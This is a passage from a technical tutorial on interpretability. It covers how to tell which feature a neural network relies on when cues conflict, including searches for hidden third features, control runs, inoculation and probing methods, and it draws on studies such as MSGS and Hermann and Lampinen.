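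Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can detect, and chooses at random when it detects both or neither. If the two objects disappear independently, only the gem is visible in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10%, and both or neither in the other 50%. The agent chooses the gem in 40% + 25%, or 65%, of the mazes. Even an agent that always chooses the line when it detects one would reach the gem in about 45% of mazes. An apparent preference for the gem can therefore partly reflect what the agent could detect. Detection isn't the whole explanation, because most agents still preferred the gem in the simplified maze, where both objects are visible.

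The experimenter should therefore inspect the images as the network receives them, after any shrinking, cropping or color conversion. It also helps to test the red-circle classifier on single objects, to check that it can still label a circle at its final size when no other cue is present.

Two visible cues can still differ greatly in how much of the image they occupy. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, point out that the standard shape-texture images spread the texture over the background as well as the object. Using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they changed only the test images, first making the background white and then also shrinking the object. The table gives the share of all answers that matched each cue, calculated from their results.

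| Test images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 38% | 5% | 57% |

The usual shape ratio rises from 21% to 89% down the table, although every row tests the same network. Wolff and Wolff attribute the increase to the smaller area of texture. The white background also makes the outline easier to find, so part of the increase probably comes from stronger shape information.

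How the software encodes the input can affect which cue a model follows, even when both cues are easy to see. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents that learn to find cheese on a dish and may end up pursuing the dish instead. The main experiments used six input channels for the dish's position and one for the cheese's. With only one channel for the dish, the agents were fairly resistant to pursuing it. Adding channels made agents trained on randomly drawn mazes much more likely to do so. The difference in the number of channels would therefore confound a comparison of cheese and dish as goals in the main experiments.

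### Tests with more than two answers

When color and shape conflict in a test with only two possible answers, a third feature's answer always matches one of theirs, so it can't be recognized as coming from a third feature. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by giving each cue as many values as there are labels. In its illustration, color, shape and size each fully predict labels 1, 2 and 3 in training. At test, a small blue triangle gets label 1 by size, 2 by shape and 3 by color. If the experimenter had considered only color and shape, repeated answers of 1 would clearly point to another cue.

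For K cues with L values each, they test all Lᴷ combinations and calculate one accuracy for each cue:

acc_k = (1/Lᴷ) Σ Pr[answer = i_k],

where i_k is the label that cue k indicates and the sum runs over all the combinations. A model that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% for that cue and 1/L for every other. With simple drawings and three labels, two of the three kinds of network they trained scored near 100% for color and about 33.3% for the rest, so color alone explained their answers.

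On photographs of faces, the networks reached 100% accuracy on new faces whose age, gender and ethnicity all indicated the same label, but none of the three cues fully accounted for their answers on other faces. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks used an unlabeled cue. That is plausible, but using several of the labeled cues together could produce the same pattern. With two labels, a network that follows the majority of the three cues is always right when they agree, and its answers match each cue 75% of the time overall. If the network instead follows an unlabeled cue that indicates the right label when the three agree and a random label otherwise, its answers match each cue 62.5% of the time. The accuracies alone could distinguish these two cases, but not every combination of labeled and unlabeled cues.

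When two cues point to different labels out of ten, a model that relies on a third, randomly varying feature will give answers that match neither cue on about 80% of the items. Unreadable images would produce the same result. The experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the answers that match neither cue depend on another property, such as the object's position.

### A procedure for the search

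The search begins with a list of every property that could have predicted the training labels. For images, reasonable candidates include position, size, brightness, contrast with the background, the separate color channels, file artifacts and the number of bright pixels. In a maze, the distance to each object is another. Simple properties should come first. Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network had to be to memorize labels based on each cue, and found that it needed about 1,200 parameters for color, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. The networks' preferences among the cues followed nearly the same order.

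The experimenter should check how well each candidate predicts the labels in the training data. A property unrelated to those labels can't be a third feature, though it may still disrupt the model's answers.

The next step is to build test items in which each candidate varies independently of color, shape and the other candidates. Five two-valued candidates have 32 combinations for each pairing of color and shape, but the test doesn't need to include them all equally often, so assigning the values at random is enough. With n items, the standard error of a candidate's effect on the share of 1s is at most about 1/√n, or 3 percentage points for 1,000 items.

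Varying a third feature independently of the two cues can overturn the conclusion. Wolff and Wolff trained networks on images that each contained two of ten features (four colors, three shapes and three textures). When features conflicted, the networks most often favored those with the most pixels. When they swapped the pixel counts of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. With equal pixel counts, they found no strong preference for color, shape or texture.

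The experimenter then fits the answers to all the properties at once. For two labels, a suitable model is

log-odds of label 1 = k + wA·a + wB·b + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ,

where a and b are the codes for color and shape from the decision model and each c is a candidate coded as +1 or −1. A large weight on a candidate makes it a likely third feature. Some properties may matter only in combination, so the fit should include products of pairs as well, at least for color and shape.

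Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, do something close to this on a large scale. They trained 298 maze agents, some to reach one object and others to reach two different objects in successive stages. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, made from four colors and six shapes. They placed each pair in 100 mazes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

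They compared three ways of predicting these choices, using a loss that is zero for a perfect prediction. Predicting the three outcomes with equal probability gave a loss of 0.368. Giving each agent a value for every color and shape, and adding the two to get an object's value, reduced the loss to 0.125. Giving each agent a separate value for every object reduced it to 0.092. The color and shape values therefore give 88% of the improvement that separate object values give. Some of the remaining 12% may come from combinations, such as a red cross being worth more to an agent than the sum of its values for red and cross, and some from fitting more numbers to the same data.

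Giving each object its own value still leaves a loss of 0.092, more than chance would produce. With three outcomes and 100 mazes per pair, random variation contributes only about 0.01. The choices must therefore also depend on the particular combination of objects in each pair.

Patterns that the fit leaves unexplained can suggest candidates for a third feature. Brown and Young found that training on one shape sometimes raised or lowered the value of another. According to their fitted similarities, diamonds are close to filled circles (1.28) but not to hollow diamonds (0.00), and rings are closer to hollow diamonds (0.73) than to filled circles (0.25). Brown and Young didn't code whether a shape is filled or hollow as a separate feature, but it would explain these numbers better than the shape's outline does.

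Shape generally mattered more than color in these mazes, unlike in the test with the yellow gem. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects, and one trained on a red cross preferred crosses. Agents trained on black goals, which were the same color as the walls, went by shape. Because the preferences varied so much with the particular color and shape, "color against shape" is too broad a description of what the agents learned. Each agent came from a single training run, so some differences between agents may also be due to the random seed.

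In a conflict test on images, the experimenter can sort the images by how badly the model fits them and look for what the worst-fitting ones have in common. Any property found this way needs to be tested on new images, because among enough candidate properties, some will match the errors by chance.

### When nobody can name the feature

Several recent methods generate candidates automatically. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies models that rank images by how well they match a phrase. In its method, one model captions all the images and another extracts the objects, settings and descriptions mentioned in the captions. The method then compares how often each of these appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole set. For the query "good" on a set of face photographs, for example, smiling faces were overrepresented in one model's top results. An experimenter could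 make the same comparison on a conflict set, using the images labeled 1 in place of the top-ranked ones.

Captions contain errors, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. If the captions mention a property in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10. The formula assumes that α and β are the same in both groups of images. If smiles are easier to notice in bright photographs, and the model ranks bright photographs higher, a preference for brightness could look like a preference for smiles.

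For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for any input. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the training data. A language model then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and *UNMASK* tests whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

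Of ten patterns selected from a large collection of sentence pairs, the language model BERT used nine and a related model, RoBERTa, used six. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. Neither model appeared to use the pattern of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although it was a strong sign of contradiction. A model may therefore not use a property that predicts the training labels, so showing that it does requires changing the property and finding that the answers change.

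Other methods need different kinds of access to the model. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only an image classifier's output probabilities to describe its cues in words. It finds, for example, that one classifier recognizes daisies by the vegetation behind them. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches a model's internal activations, but notes that it is still hard to identify the specific attributes a model has encoded.

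Sparse autoencoders also work from the activations. These networks are trained to reconstruct activations using a small number of active units, in the hope that each unit will correspond to a recognizable feature. However, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a unit can point in the direction of the correct feature without becoming active when the feature is present. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of eight selected units never changed the predicted class. Experimenters should therefore treat such units as suggestions for the list, and test them by varying the suspected property in actual images.

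### After a search finds nothing

A failed search rules out the candidates the experimenter tested, down to the smallest effect the test could detect. With 1,000 items, that effect is roughly 6 percentage points for each candidate. The search doesn't rule out properties that were not on the list or that the method can't express. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched a set of human preference data, none of their 95 candidate patterns survived. They say they can't tell from this whether the data have no surface pattern or one that their code can't express. They expect to miss properties such as topic and style. Similarly, a search based on captions will miss a color channel or a faint artifact left out of the captions.

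Overlapping cues can also produce a null result. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested classifiers that judge whether film reviews are positive, removing individual sentiment words had almost no effect, and they concluded that the classifiers did not use any of these words as shortcuts. But the edits had to preserve the review's overall sentiment, so other words still conveyed it, and the result doesn't show that the classifiers ignore sentiment words.

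The value of a negative result also depends on how much is left to explain. If color and shape predict nearly every answer on new items, a third feature isn't needed to explain those answers, although one could still matter in other images. If the item scores described earlier vary much more than they would by chance, and no candidate explains the variation, the model is using something not on the list. The experimenter should then report an unidentified influence rather than indifference between color and shape.

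Searching for a third feature may be the wrong way to explain the errors of a model that performs badly. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that the errors of weak classifiers, such as one for dog breeds, often come from underfitting or from confusion between similar classes rather than from a misleading cue. The study also found that two classifiers that detected glasses accurately relied on different features, so finding no third feature in one model doesn't rule one out in another trained for the same task.

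## Checking whether the unused feature was learned

Suppose the red-circle classifier follows color in every conflict and a search for a third feature finds nothing. This 100% color score doesn't show whether the network also learned shape. The network may have been unable to encode shape at all. It may have been able to encode shape until the ambiguous training weakened the encoding. Or it may still encode shape but not use it to answer these conflict cases.

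Two controls distinguish these cases. The first is a control run, in which the experimenter takes a copy of the network from before the ambiguous training and trains it on images where only shape predicts the label, with circles labeled 1 and squares labeled 0 in both colors. The second compares two probes for shape, one trained on the activations of the network before the ambiguous training and one on its activations afterward.

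| What happened to shape | Control run on a fresh copy | Probes for shape |
|---|---|---|
| The network could not encode it | Fails on new images | Low accuracy before and after |
| Ambiguous training weakened the encoding | Succeeds | Lower accuracy after than before |
| The encoding survived but lost to color | Succeeds | Accuracy after at least as high as before |

Two studies from 2020 show how these controls work. Their networks are small by today's standards, but the reasoning doesn't depend on size.

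### The control tasks in MSGS

Warstadt and colleagues wanted to know when language models come to prefer grammatical features over surface ones. Their test collection, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), uses four grammatical features and five surface features.

| Grammatical features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| The main verb is in the "-ing" form | The sentence contains "the" |
| The sentence has an adjective | The sentence begins with "the" |
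| The sentence has an irregular past-tense verb | "The" comes before "a" |
| The sentence is built like "Sue is eager to sleep", not "Sue is likely to sleep" | The sentence is in title case |
| | The sentence exceeds a set length |

Pairing each grammatical feature with each surface feature gives the 20 ambiguous tasks. Each of the nine features also has its own control task, in which only that feature predicts the training labels.

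Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, with three versions each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on one task at a time. They ran each of the nine control tasks once and each of the 20 ambiguous tasks with four different amounts of disambiguating data, and repeated all of these runs at three learning rates. That makes 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs per model, and 3,471 for the 13 models.

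If a model trained at a given learning rate scored below 0.7 on the control task for a feature, Warstadt and colleagues discarded its results at that learning rate for every ambiguous task with that feature. The score is a Matthews correlation, so 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy when the errors are spread evenly.

This cutoff removes models that can't learn a feature, but a model that passes may still have learned one feature much better than the other. A model that recognizes adjectives 85% of the time and title case 100% of the time passes both controls. If it then follows title case in conflicts, that may be because adjectives are harder for it to detect. Reporting the two control scores next to the conflict score lets readers judge this.

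### Why a score of 0 needs agreement items

A model that passes both controls can still fail on the ambiguous task. All MSGS test sentences come from templates absent from the fine-tuning data. In one task, which pairs the "-ing" feature with the presence of "the", a conflict sentence is "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children". It has an "-ing" main verb but no "the". Changing "that school" to "the school" makes it an agreement item, since both features then indicate label 1.

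As with the red-circle classifier, a conflict score of 0 is evidence about preference only if the model does well on the agreement items. If it scores near 0 on those too, it can't handle the new templates.

The 0.7 cutoff doesn't catch this problem. A copy trained on clear control data may transfer well to new sentences even if the copy trained on ambiguous data doesn't. Warstadt and colleagues tested the agreement items but based their exclusions on the controls alone. Anyone reusing the design should require good scores on both the agreement items and the controls.

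### Learning a feature takes less data than preferring it

Most models scored near the maximum on most control tasks. The only two features that proved difficult were adjectives and the "eager to sleep" structure, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly.

On the ambiguous tasks, by contrast, models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base favored grammatical features with any regularity, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The preference for grammar therefore appeared between about 1 billion and 30 billion words, long after the models could learn most of the features. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model first learns to represent grammatical features and learns to prefer them only after much more pretraining.

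The gap is probably real, but its size depends on how the researchers chose the features. They tried a larger set and dropped several that their models didn't encode. For example, only RoBERTa-base could learn to recognize sentences that contain a pair of antonyms. Because the remaining features were selected partly for being easy to learn, the gap looks wider than it would for grammar or meaning in general.

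The upper end of the range also comes from a single model, RoBERTa-base, which was trained on news and other web text as well as books and Wikipedia. The other 12 models were trained only on books and Wikipedia, so the kind of text may have mattered as well as the amount.

The preference also varied with the pair of features. Most models preferred grammar to sentence length even without disambiguating examples, but they strongly preferred title case to grammar. Whether a model "prefers surface features" therefore depends heavily on which surface features the test includes.

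### Inoculation measures how close the contest was

A conflict score doesn't measure how close a model was to using the other feature. Two models that follow the surface feature every time both score −1, even if one of them was close to choosing grammar. Inoculation distinguishes them by adding a little evidence against the surface feature.

Warstadt and colleagues used doses of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the training data, or 10, 30 and 100 sentences out of 10,000. A model that keeps following the surface feature gets these sentences wrong, so even 10 of them produce 50 errors over five passes through the data. The model can remove the errors by memorizing the sentences or by changing its rule, but memorizing them doesn't help on the conflict test, which uses new templates.

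| Words of pretraining | Disambiguating examples, out of 10,000, at which grammar began to overtake the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Near 0 |

Without inoculation, the models trained on 10 million and 1 billion words both strongly favored surface features. The table shows that the billion-word models were closer to favoring grammar.

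A model may need many examples because it strongly favors the surface feature or because it learns the grammatical one slowly. If a copy of the model learns the grammatical feature quickly in the control run, where nothing competes with it, slow learning is a less likely explanation. The number of examples needed also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so a comparison between models is fair only if these are the same.

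A model can stop following one feature without starting to follow the other. When irregular verbs competed with title case, the models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case but never learned to follow the verbs, so their score rose from −1 toward 0.

For the red-circle classifier, the experimenter should add equal numbers of red squares labeled 0 and blue circles labeled 1. With red squares alone, the rule "answer 1 if the object is red and round" still fits all the training data, so the network could fit the new examples without classifying by shape alone. Reasonable starting amounts are 10, 30 and 100 added images in 10,000, with several runs at each amount.

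### MSGS in the BabyLM competitions

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to pretrain language models on no more text than a child encounters, at most 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which drew 162 models. The organizers announced MSGS as a compulsory test only two weeks before the deadline for results, so that teams couldn't tailor their models to the tests they already knew. The table shows the mean MSGS scores of two winning entries and three comparison models.

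| Model | Pretraining text | Mean MSGS score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, a baseline from the organizers | 100 million words | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters | About 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 |

The five models' positive scores may not show that they all prefer grammar, because the averages probably include control tasks. *Mini Minds* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023) reports that the competition used 11 MSGS tasks, and that fine-tuned models scored above 0.9 on the controls, with one exception, and lower on the ambiguous tasks.

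Suppose that five of the 11 tasks were controls and that every model averaged 0.95 on them. RoBERTa-base's mean of 0.24 would then require an average of

(11 × 0.24 − 5 × 0.95) / 6 = −0.35

on the six ambiguous tasks, which is a preference for surface features. The same calculation gives 0.07 for ELC-BERT and 0.27 for Contextualizer. The exact figures depend on the assumed split, but a control score measures ability and a conflict score measures preference, so averaging them hides both.

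ELC-BERT and Contextualizer were trained on far less distinct text than RoBERTa-base but scored higher on the same tasks, so the amount of distinct text doesn't determine the preference for grammar on its own. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, and Contextualizer combined passages of its text in 40 different ways. Llama 2 was trained on much more text than RoBERTa-base and scored about the same, which is some evidence against the 2020 suggestion by Warstadt and colleagues that further pretraining would make the preference more consistent. The models also differ in design, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

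MSGS has since become less prominent in the competition. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) doesn't name it among the public tests, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) doesn't list it among the official 2026 tests for the text-only tracks. Researchers still discuss it, but *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the design the wrong way round. The training sentences are ambiguous and the test sentences are unambiguous.

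### What remains after ambiguous training

While MSGS tests what a model can learn, Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) looks inside trained networks. Each image in the study showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colors and one of ten textures. In the ambiguous training sets, shape always went together with either color or texture, and both features in the pair predicted the label. The third feature was irrelevant.

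They trained two kinds of image network, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then froze them. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on the activations of the upper layers. The features varied independently in the images used for the probes, so a probe for shape couldn't succeed by detecting color.

The same probes decoded all three features well above chance in untrained networks, whose random weights still pass on a lot of information about an image. Color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

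When color and shape were redundant in the training data, color became much more decodable than shape. When shape and texture were redundant, shape became more decodable than texture. In both cases, the feature that was more decodable after training had also been easier to decode before it.

Training sometimes made the unused feature less decodable than it was in the untrained network, even though that feature predicted every label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen found this for shape in two of the three AlexNet layers they examined, and for texture in one. Shape also became less decodable in ResNet-50.

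This experiment provides limited evidence about preference. Hermann and Lampinen inferred the preference from the probes alone, without running a conflict test on these networks. Which feature ranks higher also depends on the images. ResNet-50 networks trained on photographs often follow texture in the shape-texture tests described earlier, but here shape was more decodable than texture.

Features unrelated to the label also became less decodable during training, so a drop in the decodability of shape doesn't prove that competition with color caused the drop. To check, the experimenter can train another network to classify by color while shape varies independently. If the decodability of shape drops just as much in that network, it dropped because the task didn't require shape, and the redundancy between shape and color made no difference.

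### An easy feature and a hard one

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would use an easy feature over a more reliable one. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half. The hard feature was whether exactly one of two particular digits in the second half was a 1, which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. They varied the easy feature's match rate from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

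The researchers measured reliance on each feature by making one feature uninformative at a time. When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the networks used the hard one. But they had already switched to the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time, giving up accuracy for a rule that was easier to learn.

The probes recovered the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes, which can compute more complicated combinations, did little better.

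Even when the model didn't use the hard feature, probes could recover a single digit from the second half, one of the feature's parts, about 80% of the time. But if the errors on the two digits are independent, a guess at the hard feature based on both digits is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so retaining the parts of a feature doesn't mean the model has retained the feature itself.

Hermann and Lampinen describe the hard feature as suppressed, but probes could decode it only at chance in the untrained network. Shape in the image networks was decodable before training, so training could weaken it. In networks that followed the easy feature, the hard one most likely never developed, although the runs with a weak easy feature show that it could have. Besides the three cases at the start, there is therefore a fourth, in which the control run succeeds but the probe's accuracy is low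 both before and after training.

### Learnable features and retained features

Warstadt and colleagues report that models represent features they don't use, while Hermann and Lampinen report that unused features can fade or stay undeveloped. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different networks. MSGS tests what a pretrained model can be trained to use, and Hermann and Lampinen's probes test what a network contains after ambiguous training.

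A control run trains a separate copy of the model. Suppose one copy of RoBERTa learns to recognize adjectives in a control task, and another learns an ambiguous task and follows title case. The first copy's success shows that the pretrained model could have learned to use adjectives. It doesn't show that the second copy still encodes them, or even that the pretrained model did, because the first copy may have learned the feature from the control examples.

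*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen's study of patterns and symbols mentioned earlier, shows what a control run does not establish. Each of the three classes had its own pattern and its own combination of symbols. The table gives the results for networks with 100 hidden units.

| Training images | Accuracy on the pattern alone | Accuracy on the symbols alone |
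|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 39% | 100% |
| Both cues, always in agreement | 96% | 33% |
| Both cues, with the pattern wrong in 23% of images | 77% | 85% |

The networks learned the symbols perfectly in the control run, so inability doesn't explain why they did no better than chance on them after ambiguous training. Wolnitza and Dellen didn't train probes, so their results can't show whether the networks never encoded the symbols, lost the encoding, or kept it but didn't use it.

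Training time is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether the networks learned the symbols. They needed about 849 passes through the data to learn the symbols when these were the only cue, but training on both cues ended after about 46. This suggests that training stopped before the networks had learned the symbols. But when the pattern was wrong in 23% of the images, and so no longer explained all the labels, the networks learned the symbols fairly well in about 70 passes.

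Both controls are therefore worth running on the red-circle classifier, since each covers what the other misses. The fresh copy must have the same weights the tested network had before its ambiguous training, whether random or pretrained. The probes should use images in which color and shape vary independently. A high probe score still doesn't show that the network uses shape, because testing for use requires a different kind of test.

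### Retraining the last layer of the finished network

A more recent method measures how much of the unused feature the tested network itself can still use. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied image networks trained on data with a misleading cue. In one dataset, the cue was a digit overlaid on the corner of each photograph, which nearly always matched the object's class. They call the cue the spurious feature and the object the core feature.

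A network's last layer turns the activations below it into an answer. Tsoy and Konstantinov kept the lower layers from the misleading training and trained a new last layer on clean images, where the digit was random. If the object's encoding has survived, the new last layer should restore the accuracy. Any error that remains, beyond that of a network trained entirely on clean images, measures what they call core feature forgetting:

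forgetting = error(lower layers from misleading data, last layer from clean data) − error(both from clean data).

For example, a ResNet-18 made errors on 4.3% of clean test images after clean training and 25.3% after misleading training, an increase of 21 percentage points. Training only the last layer on clean images reportedly removed about 76% of that increase, leaving about 5 points attributed to forgetting. Most of the information about the object had survived, but the last layer from the misleading training made little use of it.

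The result was similar for the other datasets, which paired birds with backgrounds and hair color with gender. Across four network designs, a clean last layer removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error. This supports the assumption behind the repair method Deep Feature Reweighting that a network often learns the intended feature even when it mainly uses the misleading one.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tried the opposite combination, with lower layers trained on clean data and a last layer trained on misleading data. This caused almost no extra error for the digits and the bird backgrounds. The last layer followed the misleading cue only when the lower layers had already learned to encode it in a form the last layer could easily use. So which cue these networks followed depended mostly on their lower layers.

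The unused feature survived better here than in some of Hermann and Lampinen's networks, perhaps because the networks here were pretrained on ImageNet and could already recognize objects, while theirs started from random weights. The misleading data were also not fully ambiguous, since about 1 image in 128 had a randomly chosen digit or background. That is close to the largest dose in the inoculation experiments and may have helped preserve the core feature. A network trained from scratch on fully ambiguous data could lose more of the unused feature.

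The same test works for the red-circle classifier. The experimenter keeps all the layers except the last, trains a new last layer to classify by shape, and does the same with the starting network. If the finished network scores 95% and the starting network 80%, the ambiguous training made shape easier to use, even though the classifier followed color in every conflict. If the scores are reversed, the training made shape harder to use.

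### Training order and difficulty

Networks tend to learn easy features first, so an easy feature may dominate because it is easy or because it came first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) separates these explanations by training networks on an easy and a hard feature either together or one after the other. When networks learned the hard feature first, the gap between the two shrank but the easy feature still dominated, so order accounts for only part of the effect.

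The gap in that study is in variance, meaning how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounts for. Variance differs from decodability, because a feature that accounts for 2% of the variation can still be perfectly decodable if nothing else affects the activations in that direction. *Representation biases* (2025) therefore warns that methods that focus on the largest differences in activations can draw attention to only some of the features a network uses. One such method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. If shape doesn't appear in such an analysis of the red-circle classifier, that is weak evidence that the classifier hasn't learned it.

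The balance between features can also shift within a single training run. In one experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time and the hard feature 90%. The networks learned the easy feature first. Early in training, it became more decodable and they relied on it more. As they learned the hard feature, they relied on the easy one less, and it became less decodable, though it stayed above chance. A probe applied early in training would have shown a network that had learned only the easy feature.

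*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, the study of textured objects described earlier, reports a related effect on behavior. Networks relied less on texture, or began to rely on it later, if texture was a poor predictor of the label early in training. But further training on data where texture predicted the label well could quickly undo the benefit. Making the images less clear early on didn't reliably help if texture still predicted the label. Because early training can influence which feature a model relies on, but the influence may not last, the experimenter should repeat the conflict test and the probes on the final version if the model is trained further after the test.

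## Testing whether an encoded feature is used

Suppose the last hidden layer of the red-circle classifier holds just two numbers, a for color and b for shape, each +1 or −1 as in the decision model. The output layer returns 1 when a is positive and ignores b. A probe can read shape from b perfectly, so the network encodes shape, but changing b never changes the output.

To test whether a real classifier uses shape, the experimenter has to change the encoded shape inside the network and see whether the output changes. The experimenter usually finds the encoding with a probe first, so the probe's mistakes carry over into the test.

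A probe can miss a feature that the network uses. Suppose two activations, u and v, have the same sign for circles and opposite signs for squares, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Neither activation alone carries any information about shape. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, will normally have an accuracy near 50%, although a later layer could multiply u by v and recover shape exactly.

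A probe can also read the wrong feature. If the experimenter trains a shape probe only on red circles and blue squares, color always predicts shape, so the probe may read color instead. It will then classify a red square as a circle. Color and shape therefore need to vary independently in the probe's training images.

### Checking what the probe has learned

A powerful probe may learn a property from its own training data instead of finding it in the activations. For example, it might recognize the word "dog" in the activations of a language model and memorize that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how easily this happens. Their control tasks are unrelated to those in MSGS. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keep it the same wherever the word appears. A probe can get these labels right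 only by recognizing individual words and memorizing the label of each. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
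| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest one learns random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). *Pareto Probing* (2020) addresses the same problem by judging probes on both accuracy and complexity.

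Researchers disagree about what selectivity shows. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't contain the random labels. Its probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Because the activations identify each word, and the random label depends only on the word, a high score on random labels doesn't necessarily mean the probe is too powerful.

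High selectivity also doesn't show which of two related features a probe detects, but a control designed to separate them can. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a language model's hidden states lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position and trains a second set of probes on them. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

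For the red-circle classifier, the experimenter would shuffle the shape labels among images of the same color. If the probe's images include all four combinations of color and shape, a probe trained on the real labels should score far above one trained on the shuffled labels. If they include only red circles and blue squares, shuffling within a color leaves every label the same, so the two probes will score the same. Equal scores would therefore show that the probe could be using color instead of shape.

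### Encoded features that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a high probe score means that a task requires the feature. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

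A probe recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training (chance is 50%). The comparison covered four network designs and three properties: tense, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was singular or plural. Past-tense or all-singular training never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

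Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an earlier model had learned for individual words from other text. When the researchers started the same network with random embeddings, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, varying tense in the training task made little difference to the accuracy.

In a further experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information. Hermann and Lampinen's networks also lost some information about irrelevant features, but neither study suggests that training reliably removes everything a task doesn't need.

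These results show that a probe can't be used to determine whether the ordinary networks used or ignored tense, since it scores about the same whether or not tense could have helped. Similarly, detecting shape with a probe in a red-circle classifier pretrained on photographs wouldn't show that the classifier uses shape, since it may encode shape only because of its earlier training.

### Erasing a feature from the activations

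Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use by removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's output changes. They begin by training a linear probe for the property. The probe's weights, w, define a direction in the space of activations, and the next step removes whatever lies along it. For a probe with one weight vector, the activations h become

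h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w.

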